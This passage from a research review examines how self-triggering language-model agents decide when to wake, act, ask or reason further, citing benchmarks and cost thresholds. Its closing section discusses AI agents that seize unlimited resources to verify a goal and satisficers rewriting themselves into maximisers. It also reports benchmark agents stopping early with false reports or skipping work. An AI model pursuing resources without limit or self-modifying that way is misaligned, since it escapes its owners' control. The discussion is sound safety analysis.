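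To measure the finished suggestions, the researchers used F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's suggestions that were right, and recall is the share of real opportunities it caught. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Without the graph model, Qwen3-8B offered help almost constantly, so it had a recall of 99% but a precision of 15%, for an F1 of 26%. With the graph model, its precision rose to 57% and its recall fell slightly to 97%, for an F1 of 72%. A separate model, trained on human ratings, judged which suggestions were right.

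The graph model raised F1 for all 14 language models tested, by 16.7 points on average. Little of this gain comes from deciding when to call the language model. Calling it at every event, with everything else unchanged, lowered F1 by only 3.2 points. Keeping the trigger but replacing the relevant items with unrelated ones lowered F1 by 8.6 points. That comparison may exaggerate how much the relevant items help, since unrelated items could mislead the language model more than an empty list would. Better instructions also contributed to the gain. Without the graph model, similar instructions on style raised the language models' scores by about 4 points over the original prompt.

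The remaining gap of 12.7 points varied widely between models. It was 26.1 points for Qwen2-7B and 2.8 for GPT-5.4. A filter can still save calls to a strong model, but it may not improve that model's judgement about when to help.

This filter also saves far fewer calls than the one in the worked example. The published firing rates imply that it fired on about 81% of test events. At the prices used above, that would cut the average cost per tick from $0.10 to about $0.08. In a separate test, the researchers used the trigger to filter the output of two assistants that others had trained to offer help. It removed 21% and 25% of their calls and raised F1 by 0.9 and 1.4 points.

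The training data may partly explain why the filter fires so often. The assistant had offered help in 88% of the labelled training events. The researchers gave these examples less weight, so the two classes counted about equally in training. In the test data, only about 24% of events required help, and the share would probably be far lower for an assistant that runs all day.

F1 is especially sensitive to the share of ticks that matter. If 24% of ticks matter, the strict filter from the worked example has a precision of 86% and an F1 of 90%. If 2% matter, the same filter has a precision of 28% and an F1 of 43%. Its AUC would be the same in both cases, because AUC compares one event of each kind, regardless of how common each kind is. To predict the bill, an owner needs to know how often the filter fires on an ordinary day, which neither measure provides.

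### Whether to act, ask or stay silent

Neither measure says how high the score should be before an agent acts, either. That depends on the harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *F* the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, and *M* the harm of staying silent when the user does. Acting loses (1 − *p*)*F* on average and staying silent loses *pM*. The agent should therefore act when

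*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

With the earlier harms of 10 for a needless rollback and 100 for a broken version left running, this gives the same threshold of 1/11. An assistant that can accept meetings for its owner might do $4 of harm by accepting one the owner didn't want and $20 by letting a wanted one lapse. It should accept when *p* is above 4/24, or about 17%.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* derives this threshold and then adds the option of asking the user. Suppose interrupting the owner with a question costs $1 and always gets a prompt, correct answer. Asking is then better than silence when 20*p* exceeds 1, so when *p* is above 5%. Acting without asking is better than asking when 4(1 − *p*) is below 1, so when *p* is above 75%. The assistant should stay silent below 5%, ask between 5% and 75%, and act above 75%.

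The range in which asking is best shrinks as interruptions become more costly. If the owner is giving a presentation and a question costs $3, the assistant should ask only between 15% and 25%. If a question costs more than *FM* ÷ (*F* + *M*), here about $3.33, it should never ask. An agent that works overnight may get no answer to a 3 a.m. question until breakfast. If the invitation lapses before then, asking achieves nothing and the 17% threshold applies again.

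Horvitz tested these ideas in LookOut, a program that read emails in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with an appointment filled in. The user could correct the appointment before saving it, which reduced the harm of a wrong guess. When LookOut couldn't identify a day, it showed the whole week.

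The harms also change from moment to moment. The threshold for acting should rise when a user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and fall when a user is in a hurry, because a missed opportunity then does more harm. Timing matters too. LookOut waited longer to make its offer for longer emails, because users spent more time on them before they were ready to schedule anything. It withdrew if the user ignored a question.

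Each stage of a check needs its own threshold. A false alarm from the filter costs $0.10 for a model call. If missing an invitation costs $20 and the model will recognise any invitation it receives, the filter should fire whenever the chance of an invitation exceeds 0.10 ÷ 20, or 0.5%. In this example, the agent should call the model at 0.5%, ask its owner at 5% and act alone at 75%. A 50% threshold at every stage would miss many events worth checking.

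These thresholds work only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee that. Liu and colleagues found that their filter's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 34 percentage points on average, and by 23 after a standard correction.

A training set with too many positive cases makes scores too high, but an owner can correct for this if the events look the same in training and in use. Suppose a filter learned from equal numbers of positive and negative cases, but only 2% of real cases are positive. The odds of a positive case are then 49 times lower than in training, so a score of 50% corrects to a probability of 2%, and a score of 90% to about 16%. LookOut's initial training set had 500 emails that called for scheduling and 500 that did not, although the program could continue learning from each user's behaviour.

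Asking the user for a decision doesn't help if the agent lacks something else, such as permission to edit a file. Unlu (2026), in *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, gave one language model 24 requests that it could not complete as they stood. With ordinary instructions, it went ahead on 41.7% of them. When it was given a list of options and also had to rate its confidence, it never went ahead, but it chose correctly between asking a question, requesting access and declining only 58.3% of the time. With the same list and no confidence rating, it chose correctly 91.7% of the time. This evidence is weak because the correct answers were present in the same session and may have influenced the model.

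### How long to think about a hard case

Long reasoning can account for much of the cost even if it happens rarely. Suppose that one model call in ten leads to long reasoning, which costs $1 each time. In the worked example, only 0.7% of ticks then involve long reasoning, but the average cost per tick doubles from $0.0069 to $0.0137. An agent therefore needs to estimate the value of computation, which is the improvement in its decision minus the cost, before it reasons for longer. Several recent systems get this estimate from experience or from the model's own judgement.

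#### Stopping within one line of reasoning

Reasoning models often continue after they have found the right answer, and sometimes replace it with a wrong one. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, trained a small network called BELT to decide when a model should stop. BELT reads the model's internal activity and predicts four probabilities:

- The answer the model would give now is correct.
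- The answer it would give after finishing its reasoning is correct.
- It will have a correct answer at some later point, even if it then abandons it.
- Its present answer is the same as its final one.

A model deciding whether to stop should consider how likely it is to find a better answer, as well as its confidence in the present one. If the present answer is probably wrong, the model should continue if it is likely to find the right one later, but there is little reason to continue if the answer is unlikely to change.

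To train BELT, the researchers recorded models solving mathematics problems, made them give an answer after every four blocks of reasoning, and graded each answer. They then fitted a simple stopping rule that weighs the predicted gain in accuracy from further reasoning against a penalty for each token. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right if it answers now and a 75% chance if it uses another 8,000 tokens to finish. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.00001 per token, finishing adds a penalty of 0.08, less than the gain of 0.15, so the model should finish. If the penalty per token were twice as large, the total would be 0.16 and the model should stop.

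The four probabilities don't depend on the price, so only the simple rule has to change when the price does. Covering five prices took about 1/55 of the computation needed to train a separate controller for each. On five sets of math problems from sources not used in training, BELT cut the number of tokens by 41% for one model and 51% for another, with no loss of accuracy. It also worked on programming problems and text-based games without further training. The two models had only 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. BELT also needs access to a model's internal activity, which customers who pay per call usually don't have.

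#### Deciding when to make a new plan

An agent that takes many actions can make a plan and follow it for a while. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, define the benefit of replanning as the expected improvement in future reward from a new plan compared with the existing one. They weigh this benefit against the tokens used, the delay, and the instability caused by repeatedly changing plans. The existing plan becomes less useful as circumstances change, so the benefit of replanning grows over time and jumps after a surprise.

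They first instructed a language model to plan at fixed intervals in two test environments, one of which was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In both, planning at an intermediate frequency worked better than planning before every action or never planning. Beyond a certain point, planning more often therefore made the agent perform worse, in addition to using more computation.

The researchers then trained a smaller model to choose when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 recorded games in which a larger model had planned at intervals of between 2 and 12 steps. It then learned by reinforcement, with a reward for progress in the game and a penalty for every token in its plans. The model never explicitly calculates the benefit of planning, but a plan increases its total reward only if it improves play by more than the penalty. The trained model learned from fewer games than a comparable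 model that never planned, and it reached difficult goals more consistently. However, the game stopped while the model was thinking, so the experiment did not test the effect of delay, which would matter for an agent diagnosing a failing server.

#### Saving some of the budget for later steps

In a long task, tokens used on one step are unavailable for later ones. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of the same name that chooses between a short and a long reasoning allowance before each action. In some of its tests, the allowances were 128 and 1,024 tokens, from a total budget of 8,192. Longer reasoning on one step can reduce the number of tokens used overall by preventing mistakes. For example, an agent that notices a conflict between two calendar entries won't have to repair a mistaken change afterwards.

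To learn when this happens, the researchers saved the state of a task and completed it twice from the same point. The two attempts differed only in how long the model could reason at the next step. A small network then learned to predict the difference in final quality, *Q*, and the proportional saving in total processing, *G*. The agent chooses the long allowance if

*Q* + 0.05*G* − *aO* − *bH* ≥ 0.

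*O* is the extra allowance as a share of the remaining budget, scaled by the share of rounds still to come. *H* measures how far the budget would then fall short of covering short reasoning in every later round. The system learns the weights *a* and *b* from the same pairs of attempts. *O* rises from 0.10 with all 8,192 tokens and 20 rounds left to 0.39 with 2,048 tokens and ten rounds left, so the agent needs a larger predicted benefit before it reasons at length.

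The best test of this choice compares PORA with the same agent using a fixed allowance:

| Share of tasks completed | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory questions, key-value storage | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory questions, vector storage | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory questions, running summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
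| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

On programming, PORA solved one more problem than the agent that always reasoned at length, using about half as many tokens. On mathematics, it solved two more with 31% fewer calls to the model. On both, it saved computation without clearly improving accuracy. On the memory questions, Yan and colleagues report that PORA beat the best rival method by 17.4 to 32.9 points. Most of that lead comes from the rest of the agent, since the version that always used short reasoning was already 29.7 points ahead with key-value storage.

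The predictions are based on very little data. For the memory questions, PORA learned from at most 24 pairs, and the researchers ran each attempt only once. Shuffling the network's training data reduced the number of programming problems solved from 93 to 83, so the network had learned something useful about programming. But on the vector-storage questions, halving the weights *a* and *b* lowered success from 81.3% to 72.9%, below the success rate of always reasoning at length.

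#### Asking the model what to do next

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta, describes a Meta-Reasoning Agent that uses no training and separates a controller from the workers that do the task. In each cycle, the controller updates a short account of progress, proposes possible next steps, judges which one is worth the resources it would use given the remaining budget, and assigns the work. The language model is prompted to judge each step's value in words, and the calls it makes to do so count against the budget.

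The researchers compared this with an agent that had the same workers but chose each action in a single call. With the largest budgets, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, with average gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points per benchmark. On ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5% with the separate controller and 63.7% without it.

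Both agents were allowed 1,200 model calls on that benchmark. The simpler one used only about 18% of them and the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all, so its higher score took roughly five times as many calls. Unlike BELT, this approach made the agent compute more, which suits a difficult task where extra work keeps improving the result.

With a smaller budget, the controller's overhead can outweigh its benefit. At 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the separate controller and 62.7% without it. This overhead would be even more of a problem for a routine check of one or two calls, so this kind of deliberation should come after a filter and a short call have found a hard case. The tests of all four systems started with a task that needed doing, so they provide evidence about how long to think during a run but don't show that any of these methods can detect when a sleeping agent should wake.

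### Computing ahead in idle time

An agent can also do some of its thinking before anyone needs the result. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, studied how a computer should use idle time to work on problems it might face later. Preparing a result is worthwhile only if the chance that someone will use it, multiplied by what it would then save, exceeds its cost. If a daily briefing costs $0.10 to prepare and the owner reads it one day in five, each briefing they read costs $0.50. *IdleSpec* (2026) applies the idea to the time an agent spends waiting for a web search or a program to finish. The model drafts plans for both a useful and a useless result, then treats them as suggestions once the result arrives. This raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's average accuracy on research questions from 50.5% to 55.6%, but it didn't help on tasks where most tools responded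 faster than the model could complete a step of reasoning. An earlier method, which prepared material by guessing what the agent would need, lowered a smaller model's average accuracy from 33.2% to 29.4% because wrong guesses misled its later reasoning. Computing ahead saves time rather than tokens, and on one set of questions *IdleSpec* used 58% more tokens than an agent that simply waited.

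## Language-model agents that choose their own waking times

Claude Code's loop lets a model set its own next wake-up, and several benchmarks from 2026 test how well models make that kind of choice. Each gives an agent something to watch for and a way to wait, then records whether it responded in time. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores below apply only to the models tested at the time.

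### Naming a time or naming a condition

Microsoft Research released the most direct comparison, *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), in June 2026. It uses imitations of ten web services, including an email client, a calendar and a share-trading site, and a script changes their contents while an agent watches. Of the 100 tasks, 38 mainly require watching, such as reporting when a share price reaches $500. Another 42 require the agent to keep acting, such as opening each chat to look for an attachment. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent should still be waiting when time runs out. Without these, an agent could do well on the watching tasks by always reporting success just before the ten-minute limit.

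Each agent had one of two tools for waiting. One, called sleep, pauses the agent for as many seconds as the model chooses, which makes the agent self-triggering. With the other, wait_for, the model describes a condition in words, such as "a new email to arrive", and sets a time limit. Ordinary code, which takes little computation, then polls the page's text once a second and calls the model to check the condition only if new text has appeared.

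These are the results for GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to low:

| | sleep | wait_for |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute tasks completed | 68% | 75% |
| Watching only (38 tasks) | 76% | 92% |
| Repeated action (42 tasks) | 60% | 50% |
| Event never happens (20 tasks) | 70% | 95% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Median reaction time | 42.3 s | 51.7 s |
| 40-minute tasks completed | 56% | 69% |
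| Median cost per task | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 38.9 s | 54.8 s |

The difference in cost is the clearest result. Agents with the sleep tool paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or didn't pause at all, so GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with sleep and six with wait_for. At roughly six cents a call, the square-root rule would justify checking every ten seconds only if each second of delay cost about 36 cents. When tasks were four times as long, the median cost doubled with wait_for but quadrupled with sleep, which suggests that the model with sleep kept checking at about the same rate however long it had to wait.

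The difference in success is less certain. A gap of seven tasks in 100 could easily be chance, and even the gap of 13 on the longer tasks is borderline. But the records show a consistent fault with sleep, where GPT-5.4 often stopped too early, sometimes reporting that the event had not happened, as if the user had asked it to check once. With wait_for, it was slightly more likely to miss an event completely than with sleep.

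Sleep did better on tasks that needed repeated action, with 25 of the 42 completed, compared with 21 for wait_for. This is probably because wait_for watches only the open page, while in many of these tasks the evidence appears elsewhere, such as inside an unopened chat. GPT-5.4 also reacted faster with sleep, by 9 seconds on the short tasks and 16 seconds on the long ones. That is a small gain for five to ten times the cost, and the figures exclude tasks the agent failed.

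Two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5 9B, completed between 46% and 49% of tasks with either tool, but using sleep cost about twice as much as using wait_for. Unlike GPT-5.4, both reacted faster with wait_for. GPT-4o's median reaction time was 22.8 seconds with wait_for and 48.6 seconds with sleep.

GPT-5.4 was therefore better at specifying what to wait for than at deciding how long to wait. Some harnesses now include written advice meant to improve decisions about how long to wait. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the description of a tool that a model uses to schedule its next wake-up. The description instructs the model to consider what it is waiting for, as well as how long to sleep. It also discourages waits of five minutes, which is how long the cache described earlier lasts.

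SentinelBench simplifies the problem in two ways. Its events happen at random times, so an agent gains nothing by learning that, say, few emails arrive at night. Most of its conditions stay true once met, so a late check still succeeds.

Earlier models did much worse at timing. Gaia2, a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios in simulated smartphone apps, includes a small set of tasks that depend on acting at the right time. Maldaner and colleagues report that GPT-5 with high reasoning completed 42.1% of Gaia2 overall but none of the timing tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning did best on the timing tasks, completing 8.5%. Both models date from 2025. The requests often state when to act, so the agents failed even when they didn't have to work that out themselves.

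### Waiting through simulated weeks

An always-on assistant has to keep working for much longer than 40 minutes. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October, replays real news, market prices, Reddit posts and company filings from March 2026 onwards. Its eight tasks cover between two weeks and two months of simulated time. The clock moves only when the agent waits, so a model loses no time by reasoning at length. Gaia2's clock also counts the time a model takes to respond, which may partly explain why GPT-5 did so badly on that benchmark when set to high reasoning.

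The agents had one of three ways to wake up:

- **Sleep.** The model names a duration and wakes when it ends.
- **Watcher program.** The model writes a Python program that checks the data and returns control to the model when it finds something.
- **Scheduled jobs.** The agent wakes at times set by the researchers and can add wake-ups of its own.

The researchers tested eight models: GPT-5.6 luna and terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3.7 Plus, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They chose these partly for their low prices, and left out the stronger GPT-5.6 sol because running it through weeks of simulated work would have cost too much. They ran three to six trials of each combination of model and waking method.

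The next table shows the published scores averaged over the eight models. The last four rows give the percentage of work done correctly and on time. In the other rows, 100 is a perfect score. A forecasting score below zero means the forecasts were worse than always predicting the average rate of "yes" outcomes.

| Task | Sleep | Watcher program | Scheduled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of sharp moves in prediction markets | 10 | 9 | 12 |
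| Forecast events | −7 | −3 | −20 |
| Recognise when news has settled a question | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Recommend posts that will become popular | 33 | 34 | 27 |
| Send a daily digest | 92 | 92 | 99 |
| Report prices every hour | 68 | 88 | 85 |
| Record company filings before the market opens | 28 | 50 | 55 |
| Carry out a broker's duties by their deadlines | 54 | 47 | 63 |

No method was best on every task. Scheduled jobs did well on routine work but worst on forecasting. Agents with scheduled jobs woke most often while forecasting, and at each wake-up they tended to push their predictions closer to 0% or 100%, which made many of them overconfident. Sleep did not have the highest average on any task, but it was the best method for some models. Qwen 3.7 Plus, for example, met 90% of the broker's deadlines with sleep and 72% with scheduled jobs.

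Scheduled jobs succeeded partly because people had written a basic schedule, which woke the agent at least every six hours to look for market news and once a day for the digest. The agent could not remove these wake-ups. In one published record of the market task, GPT-5.6 luna never added any. When agents used sleep instead, they sometimes skipped whole days on the two tasks that used a web browser.

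A model can also get its interval from an example. The researchers gave agents with watcher programs a sample program that searched the news every 30 minutes. GPT-5.6 luna wrote its own version for a market on US interest rates, changing the search terms but keeping the 30-minute interval. Neither record suggests that the model calculated how often to check.

In some trials, agents planned sensibly. On 6 March 2026, GPT-5.6 terra chose to sleep until 13:40 because a US employment report was due. It warned that the market would fall one minute before the fall began. The researchers saw such anticipation in only this one trial with sleep, in three with watcher programs and in none with scheduled jobs.

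#### Differences between trials

For the five strongest models on each task, Jin and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the model, the waking method, particular combinations of the two, and chance differences between repeated trials. Differences between repeated trials accounted for the largest share on every task, which makes it hard to predict what one agent will do.

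These differences can be large. On hourly price reports, GPT-5.6 luna averaged 68% with sleep, with a standard deviation of 43 points, because some trials went almost perfectly and others failed almost completely. With scheduled jobs, it averaged 99.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

The waking method still accounted for 31% of the variation on both browser tasks, where scheduled jobs did better than sleep across the models. For recommending posts, 38% of the variation came from particular pairings of model and method, so the best method for one model may not suit another. The researchers decline to rank individual pairings because they ran so few trials.

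#### Money spent

Spending more did not reliably improve the results. Across all combinations, the correlation between cost and score ranged from −0.22 to 0.09, depending on the task. For the hourly price reports, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spent $15.10 and scored 57% with sleep, but spent $5.15 and scored 99.8% with a watcher program. The program could look up the prices and send the reports itself, so the agent needed far less model computation.

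### How trials failed and what helped

In one of the worst failures, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to send a daily digest for a month. It sent them for the first week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. The model had chosen its own wake-up time, and the harness had no way to wake it sooner.

Other agents chose a poor interval at the start and kept it. When recommending posts, the typical interval of agents using sleep changed by less than an hour from week to week. In one Qwen 3.7 Plus trial, the agent woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5, while trials in which it woke every six hours scored about 38. Credit for a recommendation falls to zero six hours after a post appears, so an agent that recommends each popular post at the first opportunity would earn half the credit on average by waking every six hours, and a quarter by waking every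 12. This twofold difference explains only part of the gap, so the poor trial must have had other faults too.

Waking on time doesn't help if the agent then does nothing. In another trial, Qwen 3.7 Plus woke on schedule every time but never took any action. Another agent with scheduled jobs missed its notifications because it had decided to wait until the number of comments settled.

Some agents also used up their budget early, even though each received a daily summary of its spending and remaining balance. With scheduled jobs, Claude Haiku 4.5's trials on the post-recommendation task covered only 23% of the month on average.

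A basic schedule that the agent couldn't remove prevented some of the worst lapses. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 42% on the daily digest with sleep and 96% with scheduled jobs. Such a schedule works when someone knows in advance how often the task needs attention, as with the digest, but helps less when the right interval is unknown.

If the agent can soon see how well it did, running several copies can also help. The researchers started three copies of the agent on the same task and each day accepted only the output of the best performer so far. They dropped weaker copies on the second and seventh days. For recommending posts, this raised the average score in all six combinations of two models and three waking methods, at about 1.6 times the cost. Qwen 3.7 Plus with sleep improved from 23.9 to 32.1. The method did not consistently improve market warnings, where a bad initial choice mattered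 less.

Giving the agent a daily record of its decisions and their outcomes helped less consistently. It raised the post-recommendation score in five of the six combinations, but lowered GPT-5.6 luna's score with sleep from 43.3 to 37.0. An agent can therefore continue with a failing approach even when it has evidence that the approach is failing.

The researchers also let a programming agent rewrite the harness every three days during the market-warning task. When GPT-5.6 sol made the changes, the score rose from 11.2 to 13.3. One of its changes limited how long the agent could sleep between news checks. When the weaker GPT-5.6 luna made the changes, the score fell to 7.3 because luna replaced the model's judgement with rules copied from a few past headlines. Each version had only three trials, so the improvement could be chance.

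All these tests assume that the harness delivers every wake-up the agent asks for. *The Agent Board* (November 2026) describes a benchmark, WaitBench, that would test this assumption. It keeps the model and tasks the same and changes only how the harness handles waiting, waking, handovers and failures. Among other things, it would check whether each wake-up arrives exactly once and what happens to a task when the agent responsible for it crashes.

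### Remembering what to do after waking

An agent that wakes at the right moment may still forget what it was meant to do. Prospective memory is the ability to carry out an intention at the right later time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), a benchmark released in July, adapts a board game that psychologists use to test this ability in people.

The agent goes through a simulated week in 80 steps. At each step, it reads a short scene, chooses an everyday action such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any earlier task is now due. Some tasks depend on information, such as the time or a new email, that the agent sees only if it asks. Instructions may also change or be cancelled during the week.

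In some versions, a heartbeat reminds the agent to consider asking for this information. The researchers compared fixed heartbeats with one that the model could switch on and set to 30 or 60 minutes. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and several smaller open models. In the table, F1 is averaged across the models and the other columns are totals.

| Version | F1 | Actions taken when not due | Requests for information |
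|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 199 | 106 |
| Written to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 118 |
| Heartbeat set by the model | 65.1% | 178 | 130 |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 172 |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 203 |

The paper's tables show that 65.1% is the average of all eight models, although its abstract attributes the figure to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 alone scored 79.1% when it controlled the heartbeat and 72.5% with no aid.

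Most of the gain over no aid from letting a model choose its own interval comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which improved from 42.0% to 71.9%. The other seven gained only about 1.5 points on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex did best with no aid. The advantage over fixed heartbeats is more widespread. Seven of the eight models did better with their own setting than with an hourly heartbeat, and six did better than with a 30-minute one.

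Frequent reminders made the agents look more often but also made them act when nothing was due. With the 30-minute heartbeat, they completed 15.8% of the tasks that depended on hidden information other than the time, compared with 10.0% when they controlled the heartbeat, but they also took almost three times as many unwanted actions. An owner who makes an agent check more often may therefore also have to make it more cautious about acting.

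Liu and Gabriel tested each combination once, on a single simulated week. The benchmark also moves the agent from one step to the next, so it measures whether an agent looks for information while awake, not whether it could choose a good time to wake up.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether models act on something nobody has asked them to remember. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi and later says they have arrived. The model should remind them about the cello. In matching conversations, the user has already dealt with the problem, so the model should not bring it up.

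GPT-5.2 with high reasoning gave a reminder in 94.9% of the cases that called for one, but correctly withheld it in only 43.9% of the matching cases that did not. The older GPT-4o gave only 42.6% of the needed reminders but handled 82.7% of the matching cases correctly. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 77.2% and 42.9%, so reasoning helped it notice when a reminder was needed but hardly reduced its false alarms. If an owner used a model like this for checks, it would catch most of what matters but also send many needless alerts.

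Models gave needed reminders less reliably in longer conversations. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 94.9% to 85.5% when the conversations were lengthened to 40,000 tokens. The best models could still answer direct questions about the same facts almost perfectly at 100,000 tokens, so they still had the information but failed to connect it with the new event.

Later work handles some of this outside the model. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (September 2026) stores each intention as a condition, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). Ordinary rules check time conditions, and a language model judges whether other events have occurred. The harness can also identify which inboxes or dashboards the pending intentions depend on, and therefore where the agent needs to look. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (November 2026) introduced another system, PRO-MEMORY, and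 tested it on PM-Bench and on records of people writing and programming.

### Agents that wake with nothing to do

What a model does when it wakes without a task also matters. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from that year three times each. He told each agent that it had no task and could do what it wanted, and gave it a memory and a way to message a person. Each run lasted ten cycles, with the agent restarted as soon as it finished a cycle.

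All 18 agents found something to do. Seven set themselves projects, four designed experiments on their own behaviour, and seven wrote mainly about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, while Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophical reflection. One o3 agent read about ant colonies, devised a search algorithm based on them, wrote a program to test it, and finally looked for bugs in the code, which it could not run.

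The study shows that a model can fill many cycles with work that nobody requested if its harness encourages activity. The line that Nous Research adds to its heartbeats is meant to prevent this. The study doesn't show that models will always invent work, because its instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and said that it must choose what to explore, and the agent had no way to go back to sleep. A direct test would give the same agents a sleep tool and measure how often they used it.

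### A heartbeat that learns its schedule

A harness could train a separate program to decide when to wake the language model, instead of asking the model itself. *Simulating Human Cognition* (Su, April 2026) proposed such a system. At each heartbeat, a learned scheduler would choose an activity for the agent, such as planning, recalling a memory, criticising its own work or resting. The scheduler would learn from records of what the agent had done and how well it had worked.

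The experiments test a much narrower claim. Su generated 1,800 imaginary days in which each hour had one of six labels, such as "rest" or "execute a task", according to rules that depended partly on the time and the weather. A small neural network then took three days of labels as input and predicted the next day's. Its predictions included all six labels in about the right proportions and were correct for 78.3% of the hours with the two rarest labels.

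In a second experiment, Su added a seventh activity that the rules allowed only around midday and retrained the network. In the published example, the network predicted this activity at 4 p.m. instead of noon.

The paper's experiments don't measure autonomy or resilience, although it concludes that a scheduling heartbeat "significantly enhances" both. They involve no language-model agent, no real task and no comparison with a fixed timer. The network learned to copy a schedule produced by Su's rules, so it did not learn which schedule leads to better decisions. There is therefore no evidence yet that the heartbeat would help an agent decide when to wake. A suitable test would compare it with a fixed timer on tasks like those in ReLiveGym, giving both the same budget.

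## Limits on the computation an agent starts by itself

A chatbot computes only when someone sends it a message, so its user limits its computation without trying to. An agent that wakes itself needs a different limit. Even the best possible stopping rule will occasionally lead an agent to use more computation on a decision than it is worth, as in the earlier choice between two repairs. Real agents also rely on rough estimates, and one that overestimates how often events occur will check too often for as long as it runs.

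The agent's goal can cause trouble too, by making one more check look worthwhile however many the agent has already made.

### Verification without end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this problem in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of highly capable AI. An agent might want unlimited resources even if it only has to make a few paperclips, rather than as many as possible. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of part of the book, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping. Taylor et al. (2016) describe an agent that has to make 1,000 paperclips and uses every resource it can get to confirm the number and rule out faulty sensors.

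The same thing can happen with an ordinary task. Suppose an agent has filed a tax form, and success is worth 1,000 to its owner. There is a 1% chance of an undetected failure, each check catches 90% of the failures that remain, and the agent can put right whatever it finds. The first check is worth

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 9.

The first check leaves a tenth of the failures for the second, which is worth 0.9, and the third is worth 0.09. If the agent subtracts 0.5 from the value of each check for the computation it uses, it should check twice and stop. It would never stop if it subtracted nothing, because every check still gains something.

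If each check carries even a tiny penalty, the agent soon stops checking. Each tenfold cut in the penalty adds only one check, so the agent would make only seven checks even if the penalty were a hundred-thousandth of its original size. Bostrom's agent keeps checking forever because the energy and machinery it uses for counting have no value under its goal.

A deadline can also end the checking. If the form has to arrive by Friday, nothing the agent does on Saturday can make it arrive on time. A request to file the form "as soon as possible" has no such end point, since the agent could file it today and keep verifying for years.

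These figures assume that each check has the same chance of catching any remaining failure, but a model that rereads the same form tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose it can never recognise 5% of failures, perhaps because it misunderstands a tax rule, and still catches 90% of all failures on the first check. The second check is then worth 0.47 instead of 0.9, and the third about 0.02. At a price of 0.5 per check, the agent should now stop after one. The failures it can't recognise leave an expected loss of 0.5 however many times it checks, though a single check by an accountant might remove most of that loss.

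### Agents that settle for enough

One proposed answer is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes it as behaviour organised around a level of aspiration. If the tax agent only has to be 99.8% sure of success, it stops after one check, which raises its confidence from 99% to 99.9%.

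The target level has to be one the agent can reach. In the paper's simple learning model, an agent never stops exploring if the level is too high. An agent that can't recognise 5% of failures can never be more than 99.95% sure of the tax form, so with a target of 99.99% it would keep checking forever.

The level also has to be set on the probability of success, or satisficing will not end the checking. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an agent that gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent gains nothing from extra pink cars, but it prefers a 99.99% chance of success to a 99.9% chance, so it will keep checking the paint.

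A satisficing rule allows modest plans but does not require them. Taylor et al. imagine a satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips. The first plan it considers may be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which easily meets this requirement.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may become a maximiser, an agent that always seeks the best result. Armstrong added a reader's example to the post. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out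 for ten and expect an average of 9, so she can meet her target only by rewriting herself.

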